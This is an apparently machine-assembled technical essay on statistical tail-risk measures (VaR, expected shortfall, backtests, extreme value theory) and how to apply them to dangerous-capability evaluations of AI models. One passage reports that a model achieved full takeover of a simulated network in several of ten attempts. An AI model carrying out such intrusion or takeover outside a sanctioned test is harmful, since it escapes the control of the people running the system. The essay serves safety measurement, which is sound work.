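Ranking forecasts by how well they pass a calibration test can put a less informed forecaster first, as Nolde and Ziegel showed by simulating a volatile asset. One forecaster, the "magician", knows the process that generates the prices. Three "historians" use only the average pattern of the last 250, 500 or 1,000 days. Over 5,000 days, losses exceeded the magician's VaR at level 0.99 on 1.08% of days and the 1,000-day historian's on 0.96%. The historian was closer to the target of 1%, but the magician had the better average score, 0.0275 against 0.0302. A similar reversal occurred for ES. Over 95,000 days, a standard calibration statistic was slightly closer to zero for the 500-day historian than for the magician, but the magician ranked first on the joint score.

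Their main simulation used a process in which each day's mean and volatility depend on recent days, with skewed, heavy-tailed shocks. They compared nine forecasting methods with an ideal forecaster who knew the process. They fitted each method to the previous 500 days and judged it on 5,000 new ones. The table gives five of the ten results for VaR and ES at level 0.975. A p-value below 0.05 means the forecast fails the calibration test. The one-sided test detects only forecasts that are too low.

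| Forecaster | Average ES forecast | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value | Log score (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.297 | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.189 (1) |
| Correct type of shock | 1.287 | 0.695 | 0.597 | 0.220 (2) |
| Normal shocks, tail taken from past data | 1.218 | 0.653 | 0.549 | 0.245 (8) |
| Symmetric heavy-tailed shocks | 1.781 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 (9) |
| Normal shocks throughout | 0.863 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.397 (10) |

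The two-sided test rejects the two worst methods but cannot distinguish among the rest, and the ideal forecaster has a lower p-value than the method in eighth place. The one-sided test gives a perfect result to a method that overstates ES by 37%. That may be acceptable to a regulator who worries only about understatement, but the test would be a poor way to choose a forecast for weighing precautions against their drawbacks.

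Nolde and Ziegel then applied six of the methods to 10,920 daily returns on the NASDAQ index from 1971 to 2016. The method that assumed normal shocks throughout came last under both joint scores and failed the calibration test. Its ES forecasts averaged 2.38%, while those of the other five averaged between 2.78% and 2.86%. The two best methods both fitted the far tail with extreme value theory, which describes the statistics of rare, large outcomes. They differed only in the shocks assumed when estimating volatility, and each ranked first under one score and second under the other. One of them still failed the more demanding calibration test, with a p-value of 0.015. Nolde and Ziegel call this puzzling and leave it for further study. A likely reason is that the test and the scores are sensitive to different errors.

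When they repeated the simulation with 250 new days instead of 5,000, the ideal forecaster beat any given rival on VaR and ES in roughly 70% to 90% of the 1,000 simulated series. In one series, the ideal forecaster came last of ten and the worst method came first, because the 250 days happened to be unusually calm. They judge that rankings need at least 1,000 outcomes to become reasonably stable. A dangerous-capability evaluation with a few dozen runs is far below that, although independent runs at one task don't go through calm and volatile periods.

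They advised the Basel Committee to use both kinds of test. A bank would first have to pass a two-sided calibration test. The regulator would then use the log score to compare the bank's forecasts with those of a standard model. They warn that a calibration test alone encourages a bank to look for the lowest capital figure that passes, instead of the most accurate one. They note that when a forecast fails a joint test, it is hard to tell whether the VaR, the ES or both were wrong.

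### Testing after every outcome

The tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of outcomes in advance. Someone who looks at the result after each run, and stops as soon as it crosses the 5% line, will reject correct forecasts far more than 5% of the time. Yet evaluators often need to act early if a reported tail looks too low. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, developed a method for banks that allows this. It uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. (The name has nothing to do with the reported ES, e.) For ES the statistic is

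E = (x − v)₊ / ((1 − α)(e − v)).

The numerator is the amount by which the outcome exceeded VaR, and the denominator is the average excess that the two reports imply. E averages 1 when both reports are right, and more than 1 when VaR is right and ES is too low. E also equals 1 + (z − e)/(e − v), so it is the identification function V₂ on a different scale.

The evidence builds up like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the forecast. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share λ of it on each outcome, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λE. The gambler may change the share from run to run but must choose it before seeing the outcome. If the reports are right, the bets are fair at best, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and reject the forecast if the capital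 reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Suppose ten runs of Model A score 0, 0, 0, 90, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the gambler always stakes a tenth of the capital. If the reported VaR is 0 and the reported ES is 25, E is x/5, so a score of 0 multiplies the capital by 0.9, a score of 10 by 1.1, and a score of 90 by 2.7. If the reported ES is instead the true value of 50, E is x/10, and the factors are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.8.

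| After run | Score of that run | Capital against an ES of 25 | Capital against an ES of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 90 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.77 |

These ten runs contain each score exactly as often as Model A produces it. At this rate the capital against the understated report grows by 28% every ten runs and reaches 20 after about 120 runs, while the capital against the true report shrinks. The fixed-size calibration test needed about 80 runs for an even chance of detection, so being able to stop at any time requires more runs, but not prohibitively many. The size of the stake also matters, because a gambler who bet everything would lose it all on the first run that scored 0 and could never recover.

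*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies how many outcomes the method needs in cases like this one, where VaR is right but the forecaster understates the gap between VaR and ES by a given factor. It derives approximate lower bounds on that number and compares them with simulations. An evaluator could use these results to check before testing whether the planned number of runs has any chance of exposing an understatement of a given size.

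The method's main weakness is its dependence on the reported VaR. Suppose Model B has a true VaR of 40 and a true ES of 50 at level 0.8, but the developer reports a VaR of 30 and an ES of 50. E then averages 3, and the capital can grow quickly even though the reported ES is right. A rejection means that at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the evaluator has to look at the exception count to find out which.

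Without further assumptions, the test needs a VaR forecast as well as an ES forecast. According to *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026), Wang and colleagues proved that no non-negative statistic of one loss and its ES forecast averages at most 1 for every adequate forecast and more than 1 for every understated one. Counting outcomes above the reported ES is valid but weak, because it misses tail losses that have grown larger without becoming more frequent. The evaluator also cannot substitute a VaR estimated from earlier data, because any error in the estimate pushes the average above 1 even when the ES is correct.

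Wang and Yu solve this by computing the gambler's capital for every plausible VaR and keeping the lowest result. For market data, they need a model of how volatility changes from day to day. They also give a simpler version for independent outcomes from the same distribution, in which an initial batch of outcomes sets a lower limit on the plausible VaR. They consider this version impractical for finance, but its assumptions fit repeated runs of one model version on one task much better than they fit market returns. An evaluator could use it when a developer has published a tail mean without a quantile.

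### When consistent scores disagree

Two consistent scores can rank a pair of wrong reports differently. For Model A, the log and quadratic scores rank ES reports of 25 and 100 in opposite orders when both reports give the correct VaR of 0. More data will not remove this disagreement, because the rankings differ even in expected penalty.

A Murphy diagram shows where the disagreement comes from. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced these diagrams for single statistics and named them after Allan Murphy, a meteorologist who drew similar ones for weather forecasts in 1977. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) extended them to VaR and ES in *Murphy Diagrams*. The method splits a score into very simple ones, each tied to a single threshold η. In the notation used here, the simple score for ES is η if the reported ES is at least η, and z if it is lower. This can be read as the choice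 of a decision-maker who can pay η for full protection or go without and bear the tail. The report determines the choice, and a wrong report matters only if it leads to the wrong choice.

The next table gives the expected charge for three reports on Model A at a few thresholds. A Murphy diagram plots the expected charge over all thresholds, with one curve for each report.

| Threshold η | Reported ES of 50 (true) | Reported ES of 25 | Reported ES of 100 |
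|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 120 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The report of 25 leads the decision-maker to forgo worthwhile protection at thresholds between 25 and 50, while the report of 100 leads them to pay too much for protection at thresholds between 50 and 100. Joint scores differ in how they weight these thresholds. The log score weights each threshold η by 1/η², which favours low thresholds and so penalises the understatement more. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalises the overstatement more because that error covers a wider range.

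One forecast dominates another if its curve is not higher at any threshold. For Model A, an ES of 40 dominates an ES of 25, since it leads to the wrong choice only between 40 and 50. In a full comparison of VaR and ES forecasts, the same must hold for a second set of curves for VaR. A dominant forecast does at least as well under every score in the family, so the choice of score cannot reverse the ranking. In theory, a forecaster who knows everything another does and more is guaranteed to dominate if both make the best use of what they know. But Nolde and Ziegel report that one forecast almost never dominated another in the data examples of the original work on these diagrams. Ziegel and colleagues provide a hypothesis test for dominance, which they try on returns from the American S&P 500 and German DAX indices.

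VaR errors can complicate comparisons between rival forecasts. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024), which deals with dividing a bank's total ES among its branches, finds that the diagrams for the branches depend on the forecast of the bank's total VaR. According to the paper, the comparison is completely fair only when the rivals use the same total VaR forecast. The same caution would apply to an evaluator who divided a total tail mean among groups of tasks.

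When the curves cross, the evaluator has to decide which thresholds matter. If a developer has committed to adding safeguards once ES reaches 40, the penalty at η = 40 measures how useful a forecast is for that decision, and the report of 100 does better there than the report of 25. But a score that used only this threshold would be a poor incentive, because every report of 40 or more would get the same penalty. A strictly consistent score has to put some weight on every threshold, though the evaluator can put most of the weight near thresholds that would change a decision.

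## Tail measures on pass-or-fail and graded results

Many evaluations mark each attempt as pass or fail, or grade it on a short rubric, rather than scoring it from 0 to 100. Large numbers of runs then share the same value, which makes VaR and ES uninformative in some cases and easy to miscalculate in others.

### Pass-or-fail outcomes

Let X be 1 if an attempt at a dangerous task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the success rate. A fraction 1 − p of the outcomes are 0, so the quantile is 0 at every level up to 1 − p and 1 at every level above that.

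If p is at most 1 − α, then α is at most 1 − p, so VaR is 0. ES averages the quantiles between α and 1, a range of length 1 − α. The quantile is 1 over a length p of that range and 0 over the rest, so ES is p/(1 − α). If p is larger than 1 − α, every quantile from α upwards is 1, so VaR and ES are both 1.

| Success rate | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.2 |
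| 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |

Up to a rate of 5%, ES is 20 times the rate and VaR adds no information. Above 5%, neither measure changes with the rate. In AISI's first simulated network, Mythos Preview achieved full takeover in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. If those were the true rates, VaR and ES would both be 1 for each version, and a reader who saw only these measures would miss that the rate had doubled.

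Giving every success the same severity N does not help, because it only multiplies the ES figure above by N. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) work through this case in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, using a bond that loses N with probability p.

Pass-or-fail outcomes are also an exception to the rule that ES needs VaR to be scorable. Gneiting sets out a principle, due to Osband, that any one-to-one function of an elicitable statistic is elicitable too. The success rate is a mean, so squared error elicits it, and up to a rate of 1 − α the ES is a fixed multiple of the rate. An evaluator can therefore score a reported ES of r, between 0 and 1, with ((1 − α)r − x)². If the true rate is above 1 − α, the best allowed report is 1, which is correct. (Ziegel's result that no score exists for two-outcome distributions lets the two outcomes be any numbers. Here they are fixed at 0 and 1.)

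A developer whose outcomes are all pass or fail should therefore report only the rate and the number of attempts. The joint score offers no advantage, because when the reported VaR is 0 it reduces to a score for the rate.

The advice changes if the tail is measured across tasks, with each task's success rate as the outcome. Suppose one model succeeds in 10% of attempts at each of 100 tasks, while another always succeeds at ten tasks and never at the other 90. Both have an overall success rate of 10%, but at level 0.95, VaR and ES are both 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second. This analysis needs many attempts per task, because with only one, every outcome is 0 or 1 again. Angell and colleagues, for example, drew 10,000 answers for each question.

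Evaluators can also turn graded outcomes into pass-or-fail ones by setting a threshold. Eshra and colleagues measure severity on a graded scale, as the number of tokens in an answer or as a repetition score from 0 to 1, but report the probability of reaching a set threshold. With one threshold, that probability is again the only thing to report. Probabilities at many thresholds let evaluators estimate tail measures, because ES equals VaR plus 1/(1 − α) times the area under the curve of P(X > x) beyond VaR.

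### Ties and the wrong tail mean

For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, VaR at 0.95 is 0 and ES is 0.2. Many descriptions of ES call it the average of the outcomes at or above VaR, but that formula gives 0.01 here because every outcome is at or above 0. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above VaR is also wrong, since it gives 1.

The formula fails because too many outcomes tie at VaR. The tail should contain exactly 5% of outcomes, and here it should consist of the 1% that are successes and another 4% that are failures. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that the popular definition is wrong in general and give a correct one:

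ES = λ VaR + (1 − λ) M, where λ = (F(VaR) − α)/(1 − α)

M is the mean of the outcomes strictly above VaR, and F(VaR) is the share of outcomes at or below it. If no outcome exceeds VaR, ES equals VaR. In the example, λ is (0.99 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.8, so ES is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

An evaluator can sort the n runs and average the worst (1 − α)n of them, giving the last run a fractional weight if that number is not whole. With six runs and α = 7/12, the tail is two and a half runs, so the third-worst run gets half the weight of each of the two worst.

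Ties are just as common with rubrics. Suppose a rubric grades each run from 0 (no useful help) to 4 (a complete working answer), and a developer retrains the model so that eight runs fall from grade 2 to grade 1.

| | Runs at grades 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 | Mean at or above VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 25, 12, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.27 |
| After | 60, 33, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.57 |

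The worst five runs are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 in both cases, so ES does not change. The mean at or above VaR rises, even though eight runs got better and none got worse. Using this formula would penalise a developer for making the model safer.

The wrong formula also jumps when the level changes slightly. For the model with a 1% success rate, it gives 0.01 at every level up to 0.99 and 1 at every level above. ES rises smoothly from 0.2 at level 0.95 to 0.5 at 0.98 and 1 at 0.99. Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES is continuous in the level. They also show that the conditional mean, which the wrong formula computes, is not subadditive. If two harms each occur in 3% of runs and never together, the wrong formula at level 0.95 gives 0.03 for each and 1 for their total, whereas ES gives 0.6 for each and 1 for the total.

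These problems also arise outside AI evaluation. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* develops the theory for discrete losses because models built on scenarios and finite samples are common.

### When the quantile is not unique

Suppose a model succeeds in exactly 5% of attempts. At level 0.95, VaR is 0 by the definition used here, but every number from 0 to 1 is a valid 0.95-quantile. Fissler and Ziegel show that their joint scores are then consistent but not strictly consistent. As with Models A and B, a forecaster can report any VaR in the interval, such as 0.9, without getting a worse score, but the reported ES still has to be 1.

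A better score generally can't fix this. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, prove that a statistic with several correct values can be elicitable in one of two ways, but not both: a score rewards either any one of the correct values or only a report of the whole set. Quantiles are elicitable in the first way, so no score can make forecasters report the whole interval. In general, no score can make them report its lower end either, which is the value VaR refers to. The practical answer is to accept any number in the interval as correct, as Fissler, Liu and colleagues do.

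With 100 equally likely runs and a level of 0.95, the quantile lies between the scores of the 95th and 96th runs, so it is unique only if those scores are equal. In the rubric example, both runs are at grade 2 before the retraining, so the only quantile is 2. On a fixed set of 901 prompts, 95% is 855.95 prompts, which is not a whole number, so the quantile is always unique.

Problems also arise when the success rate is close to 5%. At 4.9%, the only correct VaR is 0, but reporting 1 instead adds just 0.02 to the expected log score when the ES is right. If the true rate is exactly 5%, about half of all evaluators will estimate a VaR of 0 and the rest a VaR of 1, and more runs will not make them agree. Acerbi and Tasche note that the sample tail mean converges here even though the sample quantile does not.

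### Changing the scale

Evaluators often take logarithms of quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as damage in dollars or the time a task would take a human. Taking logs keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the quantile of the logs is the log of the quantile. The same is true of any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale.

Tail means do not have this property, since an average of logs is not the log of an average. Suppose Model D causes $10,000 of damage in 98 runs out of 100 and $10 million in the other two. Model F causes $1,000 in 90 runs and $1 million in the other ten.

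| | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 | VaR of log damage (base 10) | ES of log damage (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | $10,000 | $4.006 million | 4 | 5.2 |
| Model F | $1 million | $1 million | 6 | 6 |

VaR ranks Model F as more dangerous on both scales. ES rates Model D as four times as dangerous as Model F in dollars, but less dangerous in logs. On the log scale, each of Model D's two disasters scores only one point higher than a million-dollar loss from Model F, and the three low-loss runs in Model D's tail pull its average below Model F's.

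For damage or deaths, the original scale seems right, because a loss ten times as large is ten times as bad for the people who bear it. Task time has no such natural scale, because nobody knows whether a model that can do an eight-hour task is twice as dangerous as one that can do a four-hour task or only slightly more dangerous. Developers who report a tail mean of task times should therefore say whether they averaged the times or their logs, and check whether the other choice changes the ranking. They can safely report the log of ES in place of ES, since readers can convert it back, but readers can't recover ES from the average of the logs.

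The mean of the rubric grades in a tail depends on how the grades are numbered. On a rubric with five grades numbered 0 to 4, a tail with grades 3 and 3 has the same mean as one with 2 and 4, but if the top grade were numbered 10 instead, the means would be 3 and 6. The share of runs at each grade does not depend on the numbering. Reporting these shares takes only a few numbers, and readers can use them to compute VaR and ES with whatever numbering they prefer.

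### Ranking models by tail log-risk

*SHARP*, from January 2026, shows how much these points matter on real data. It concerns social harms such as biased or unreliable answers, not dangerous capabilities. Eleven language models each answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models acted as judges and rated every answer without knowing which model wrote it. (Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the eleven.) *SHARP* turns the ratings into four scores h between 0 and 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, and combines them into a harm score and a log-risk:

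H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H)

A constant of 10⁻⁶ keeps the logarithm finite. The ranking uses the mean of L over prompts where L is at or above its VaR at level 0.95. The next table shows seven of the eleven models, with 95% bootstrap intervals from recomputing this mean on random resamples of the prompts.

| Model | Mean L | Tail mean of L (interval) | Tail mean of H |
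|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 0.967 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 0.998 |

The bootstrap separates 44 of the 55 pairs of models. Leaving out either of the judges that were also contestants reverses the order of three pairs.

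*SHARP* argues that averages hide differences in the tail, but its own results support this only weakly. The mean and the tail mean rank all eleven models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. *SHARP* gives the choice between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that would flip, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The abstract mentions more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar average risk, but no pair in the main results fits that description.

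The conditional-mean formula causes little error here. No model's VaR was 0, because the formula would then have returned that model's overall mean, and every reported tail mean is at least 3.9 times the overall mean. Ties at higher values should be rare, since each score combines many ratings from three judges. Without ties, the formula averages the worst 46 prompts instead of the worst 45.05, which understates ES by about 2% at most. An error of that size could reverse the order of only one pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, whose tail means differ by 0.028.

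Those two models are the only pair whose order clearly depends on the log. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks slightly safer by the tail mean of L, and Qwen3-235B by the tail mean of H. The bootstrap interval for their difference runs from −0.89 to 0.65, so it does not show which is safer.

The log matters much more for the size of the differences. The highest tail mean is five times the lowest on the log scale, but only 1.3 times on the original scale. Raising H from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-risk as raising it from 0 to 0.9, and the judges' ratings don't show that these two increases are equally harmful. *SHARP* describes the scores as ordinal, not as calibrated probabilities, so its statement that the worst model has over four times the tail risk of the best depends on the choice of scale.

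The constant inside the logarithm also affects the average. A prompt with the maximum score in one dimension contributes 13.8 from that dimension alone, which adds 0.30 to an average over 46 prompts. With a constant of 10⁻³, it would add 0.15.

The choice of scale also affects *SHARP*'s proposal to exclude any model whose tail mean of L exceeds a set tolerance. A regulator could convert a VaR tolerance from one scale to the other, but not a tolerance on the tail mean, because two models with the same tail mean of L can have different tail means of H.

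## Estimating a tail that few test runs reach

An evaluation with 200 runs has ten in its worst 5%, five in its worst 2.5% and two in its worst 1%. *SHARP* had about 45 prompts in its worst 5%, and its intervals still did not separate a fifth of the pairs of models. To learn about outcomes rarer than those in their runs, evaluators have to assume something about the shape of the tail or sample in a way that makes rare outcomes common.

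### The empirical estimates and their errors

The simplest way to estimate VaR and ES is to apply their definitions to the observed scores. With 200 runs at level 0.95, VaR is the 190th score in ascending order, and ES is the average of the ten scores above it.

The standard error of the ES estimate is roughly the standard deviation of z divided by √n, where z = v + (x − v)₊/(1 − α) is the adjusted outcome in the joint score and v is the estimated VaR. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent method, which raises every score below VaR to VaR, takes the standard deviation of the result, and divides it by (1 − α)√n.

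The standard error for VaR is √(α(1 − α)/n)/f, where f is the density of outcomes at VaR. If few outcomes lie near VaR, f is small and the estimate is unstable. This density is hard to estimate from a small sample, so Chen and colleagues use the bootstrap for VaR instead.

The next table applies these formulas to 200 independent runs at level 0.95. In the power-law rows, P(X > x) = x^−β for x above 1, where β is the tail index.

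| Distribution of outcomes | Standard error of VaR | Standard error of ES |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% of VaR | 11% of ES |
| Power law, β = 3 | 10% of VaR | 21% of ES |
| Power law, β = 2.2 | 14% of VaR | 50% of ES |

Heavy tails hurt the ES estimate much more than the VaR estimate. When β is between 1 and 2, ES is finite but the standard error of its estimate is infinite.

These are the true standard errors. An evaluator has to estimate them from the same runs used to estimate ES, and if those runs miss the worst outcomes, both the ES and its standard error will look small. Suppose a model causes a loss of 10 in 6% of runs, a loss of 1,000 in one run in 500, and no loss otherwise. Its ES at 0.95 is 49.6. Two out of three samples of 200 runs will miss the large loss, and the evaluator will then estimate an ES of 10 or less, with a standard error of at most about 3. If the large loss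 does occur, the estimate will be at least 100, so no sample of 200 runs gives an estimate near the true value.

Bartl and Eckstein (2024) prove in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* that this is a general problem with heavy tails. The usual normal approximation implies that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the sample grows. For a power law, that chance falls only about as fast as n^−(β−1), so at β = 2.2 doubling the sample cuts it by only slightly more than half. The approximation also holds only if the quantiles change continuously at level α, but evaluation scores often have gaps there. For example, Model A's quantile jumps from 0 to 10 at level 0.8.

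Bartl and Eckstein propose a more robust estimate. They split the sample into blocks, estimate ES in each, and find the range in which the middle block estimates lie. If the full-sample estimate falls outside this range, they replace it with the nearest endpoint. In a million simulated samples of 3,250 outcomes with β = 2.2 and a tail of 10%, the ordinary estimate was off by more than 1 in 1.4% of samples, and the new one in 0.16%. The true ES was about 5. The largest ordinary estimate was 99, and the largest new one was 7.8.

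The method needs more data than most dangerous-capability evaluations have. The simulation used blocks of 250 outcomes, with 25 in each block's tail. Splitting 200 runs into ten blocks would leave only one run in each block's 5% tail. With Bartl and Eckstein's constants, their guarantee for a 5% tail applies only from about 100,000 runs, though they expect better constants are possible.

### Several attempts at the same task

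Runs on the same task tend to have similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 200 runs are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the z values of two attempts at one task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the ES estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be with 200 independent runs. The estimate is only as precise as one from about 36 independent runs, fewer than two of which would be in the worst 5%.

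This correction is right if the 20 tasks are a sample from a wider population. The evaluator can then get a more accurate interval by resampling whole tasks in the bootstrap instead of single runs. But if the reference distribution consists of exactly these 20 tasks, sampling error comes only from variation between attempts at the same task.

Finance methods for dependent data, such as the one in *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence*, deal with dependence between market days, which weakens as the days get further apart. Dependence between attempts at the same task doesn't weaken this way, because the tenth attempt is as closely related to the first as the second is.

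A different error arises when the evaluator computes the tail over tasks, using each task's success rate as the outcome. Suppose a model succeeds in exactly 1% of attempts at every task, and the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each. By luck, some tasks will show three or four successes. The worst 5% of tasks will average about 3.4%, although the true tail mean is 1%. The empirical ES is too low on average within a single pool of runs, but here it is too high because the evaluator selects the tasks with the largest upward errors. Making more attempts at each task reduces this error, but adding tasks does not.

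### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory lets an evaluator learn about the far tail from less extreme outcomes. The evaluator picks a threshold u below VaR and looks at how far outcomes exceed it. For nearly all common continuous distributions, these excesses roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. For heavy tails, ξ is positive and equals 1/β. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the tail has a maximum.

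Let s be the share of outcomes above u, divided by 1 − α. Then

VaR = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1)

ES = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u))/(1 − ξ).

*The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) derives the second formula from a property of the generalised Pareto distribution. If the excesses over u follow this distribution, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The distribution's mean is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so setting v to VaR gives the average excess over VaR, and adding VaR to that gives ES.

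They apply the formulas to 2,167 Danish fire losses of more than a million kroner each. Of these, 109 exceed the threshold of 10 million, and the fit gives ξ = 0.50 and σ = 6.98. VaR at 0.99 is 27.3 million kroner, with a confidence interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. ES is 58.2 million, with an interval from 41.6 to 154.7 million. The data determine VaR fairly well, but the upper limit for ES is 2.7 times the estimate.

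The interval is so wide because ES depends strongly on ξ. When ξ is between 0 and 1, the ratio of ES to VaR approaches 1/(1 − ξ) far out in the tail. The limit is 1.25 for ξ = 0.2, 2 for ξ = 0.5 and 5 for ξ = 0.8. At ξ = 1 the tail mean becomes infinite. The average of the worst runs in a sample is always finite, so we cannot tell from the empirical estimate alone that the true tail mean is infinite.

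Multiplying VaR by the limiting ratio can understate ES. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, fitted the distribution to stock-market losses after adjusting for changing volatility, and found ξ = 0.224. This gives a limiting ratio of 1.29, but the actual ratio is 1.52 at level 0.95 and 1.42 at 0.99. A normal distribution would understate ES even more, with ratios of 1.25 and 1.15.

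A threshold set too low may include outcomes that do not follow the curve, and one set too high leaves too few excesses for a reliable fit. In simulations with 1,000 heavy-tailed outcomes, McNeil and Frey found that quantile estimates were stable with more than about 50 excesses and most accurate with about 100. An evaluator with 200 runs would have to treat the upper half of them as the tail to get 100 excesses.

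*Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) gives the standard error of the estimated ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. If the true ξ is 0.5 and the evaluator uses the top 20 of 200 runs, the standard error is 0.34. Two standard errors either way give a range from −0.17 to 1.17, so the evaluator could not distinguish a tail with a maximum (ξ < 0) from one with an infinite mean (ξ ≥ 1).

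Troop and colleagues also correct the bias that a low threshold causes. In simulations at level 0.998, with samples of 5,000 to 50,000 outcomes, their method was more accurate than both the empirical average and the uncorrected fit in almost every case. In most cases, its 95% intervals contained the true ES about as often as they should, but for the least favourable distribution they did so only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 outcomes.

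The curve suits measurements of damage, time or length of output. It is of little use for scores from 0 to 100, because the maximum is already known and many runs may tie at it, and of no use for pass-or-fail results. Later outcomes cannot properly settle a dispute about the tail index ξ, because no scoring function elicits it.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast the worst of n queries from a much smaller set. Each query has some probability of producing bad behaviour, and they forecast the probability exceeded by only one query in n.

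The method assumes that the negative logarithm of this level falls as a power of n. Suppose the level is one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n. The level would be 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the top 0.01%, and about 1 in 60 for the top 0.001%. Jones and colleagues fit the relationship to the ten highest chances in the evaluation set.

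They tested the forecasts on four models, extrapolating from 100, 500 and 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000. The baseline fitted one log-normal curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the most dangerous ones.

| | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute log error (base 10) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the actual worst query | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The tail method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method is clearly better than the baseline, but a single forecast may still be badly wrong, and it comes without an uncertainty estimate.

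Among n independent queries, there is about a 63% chance that at least one exceeds the level that one query in n exceeds on average. Even a perfect forecast of that level would therefore be too low for the worst query about 63% of the time, whereas Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method should be too low half the time. The tail method was too low only 34% of the time, so it seems to forecast too high. This fits a later experiment in the paper, in which the forecasts were slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations. For safety, forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low.

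The method forecasts extreme quantiles, not a tail mean, and the two can differ greatly. In the example above, the 0.99-quantile is one in a million. If the fitted relationship holds throughout the tail, the average chance over the worst 1% of queries is about 130 in a million. More than nine tenths of that average comes from the worst 0.1% of queries, and an evaluation set of 1,000 would contain about one of these. An ES calculated from these forecasts would therefore depend almost entirely on the extrapolation.

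All the forecasts apply to one distribution of queries, which Jones and colleagues assume is the same in evaluation and deployment. They point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and that people may start using it in new settings.

### Making rare outcomes common

When an outcome is rare, most directly sampled runs miss it. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is sufficiently rare. Two recent methods avoid this problem by oversampling the rare outcomes and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

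Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's chance of giving a harmful answer.

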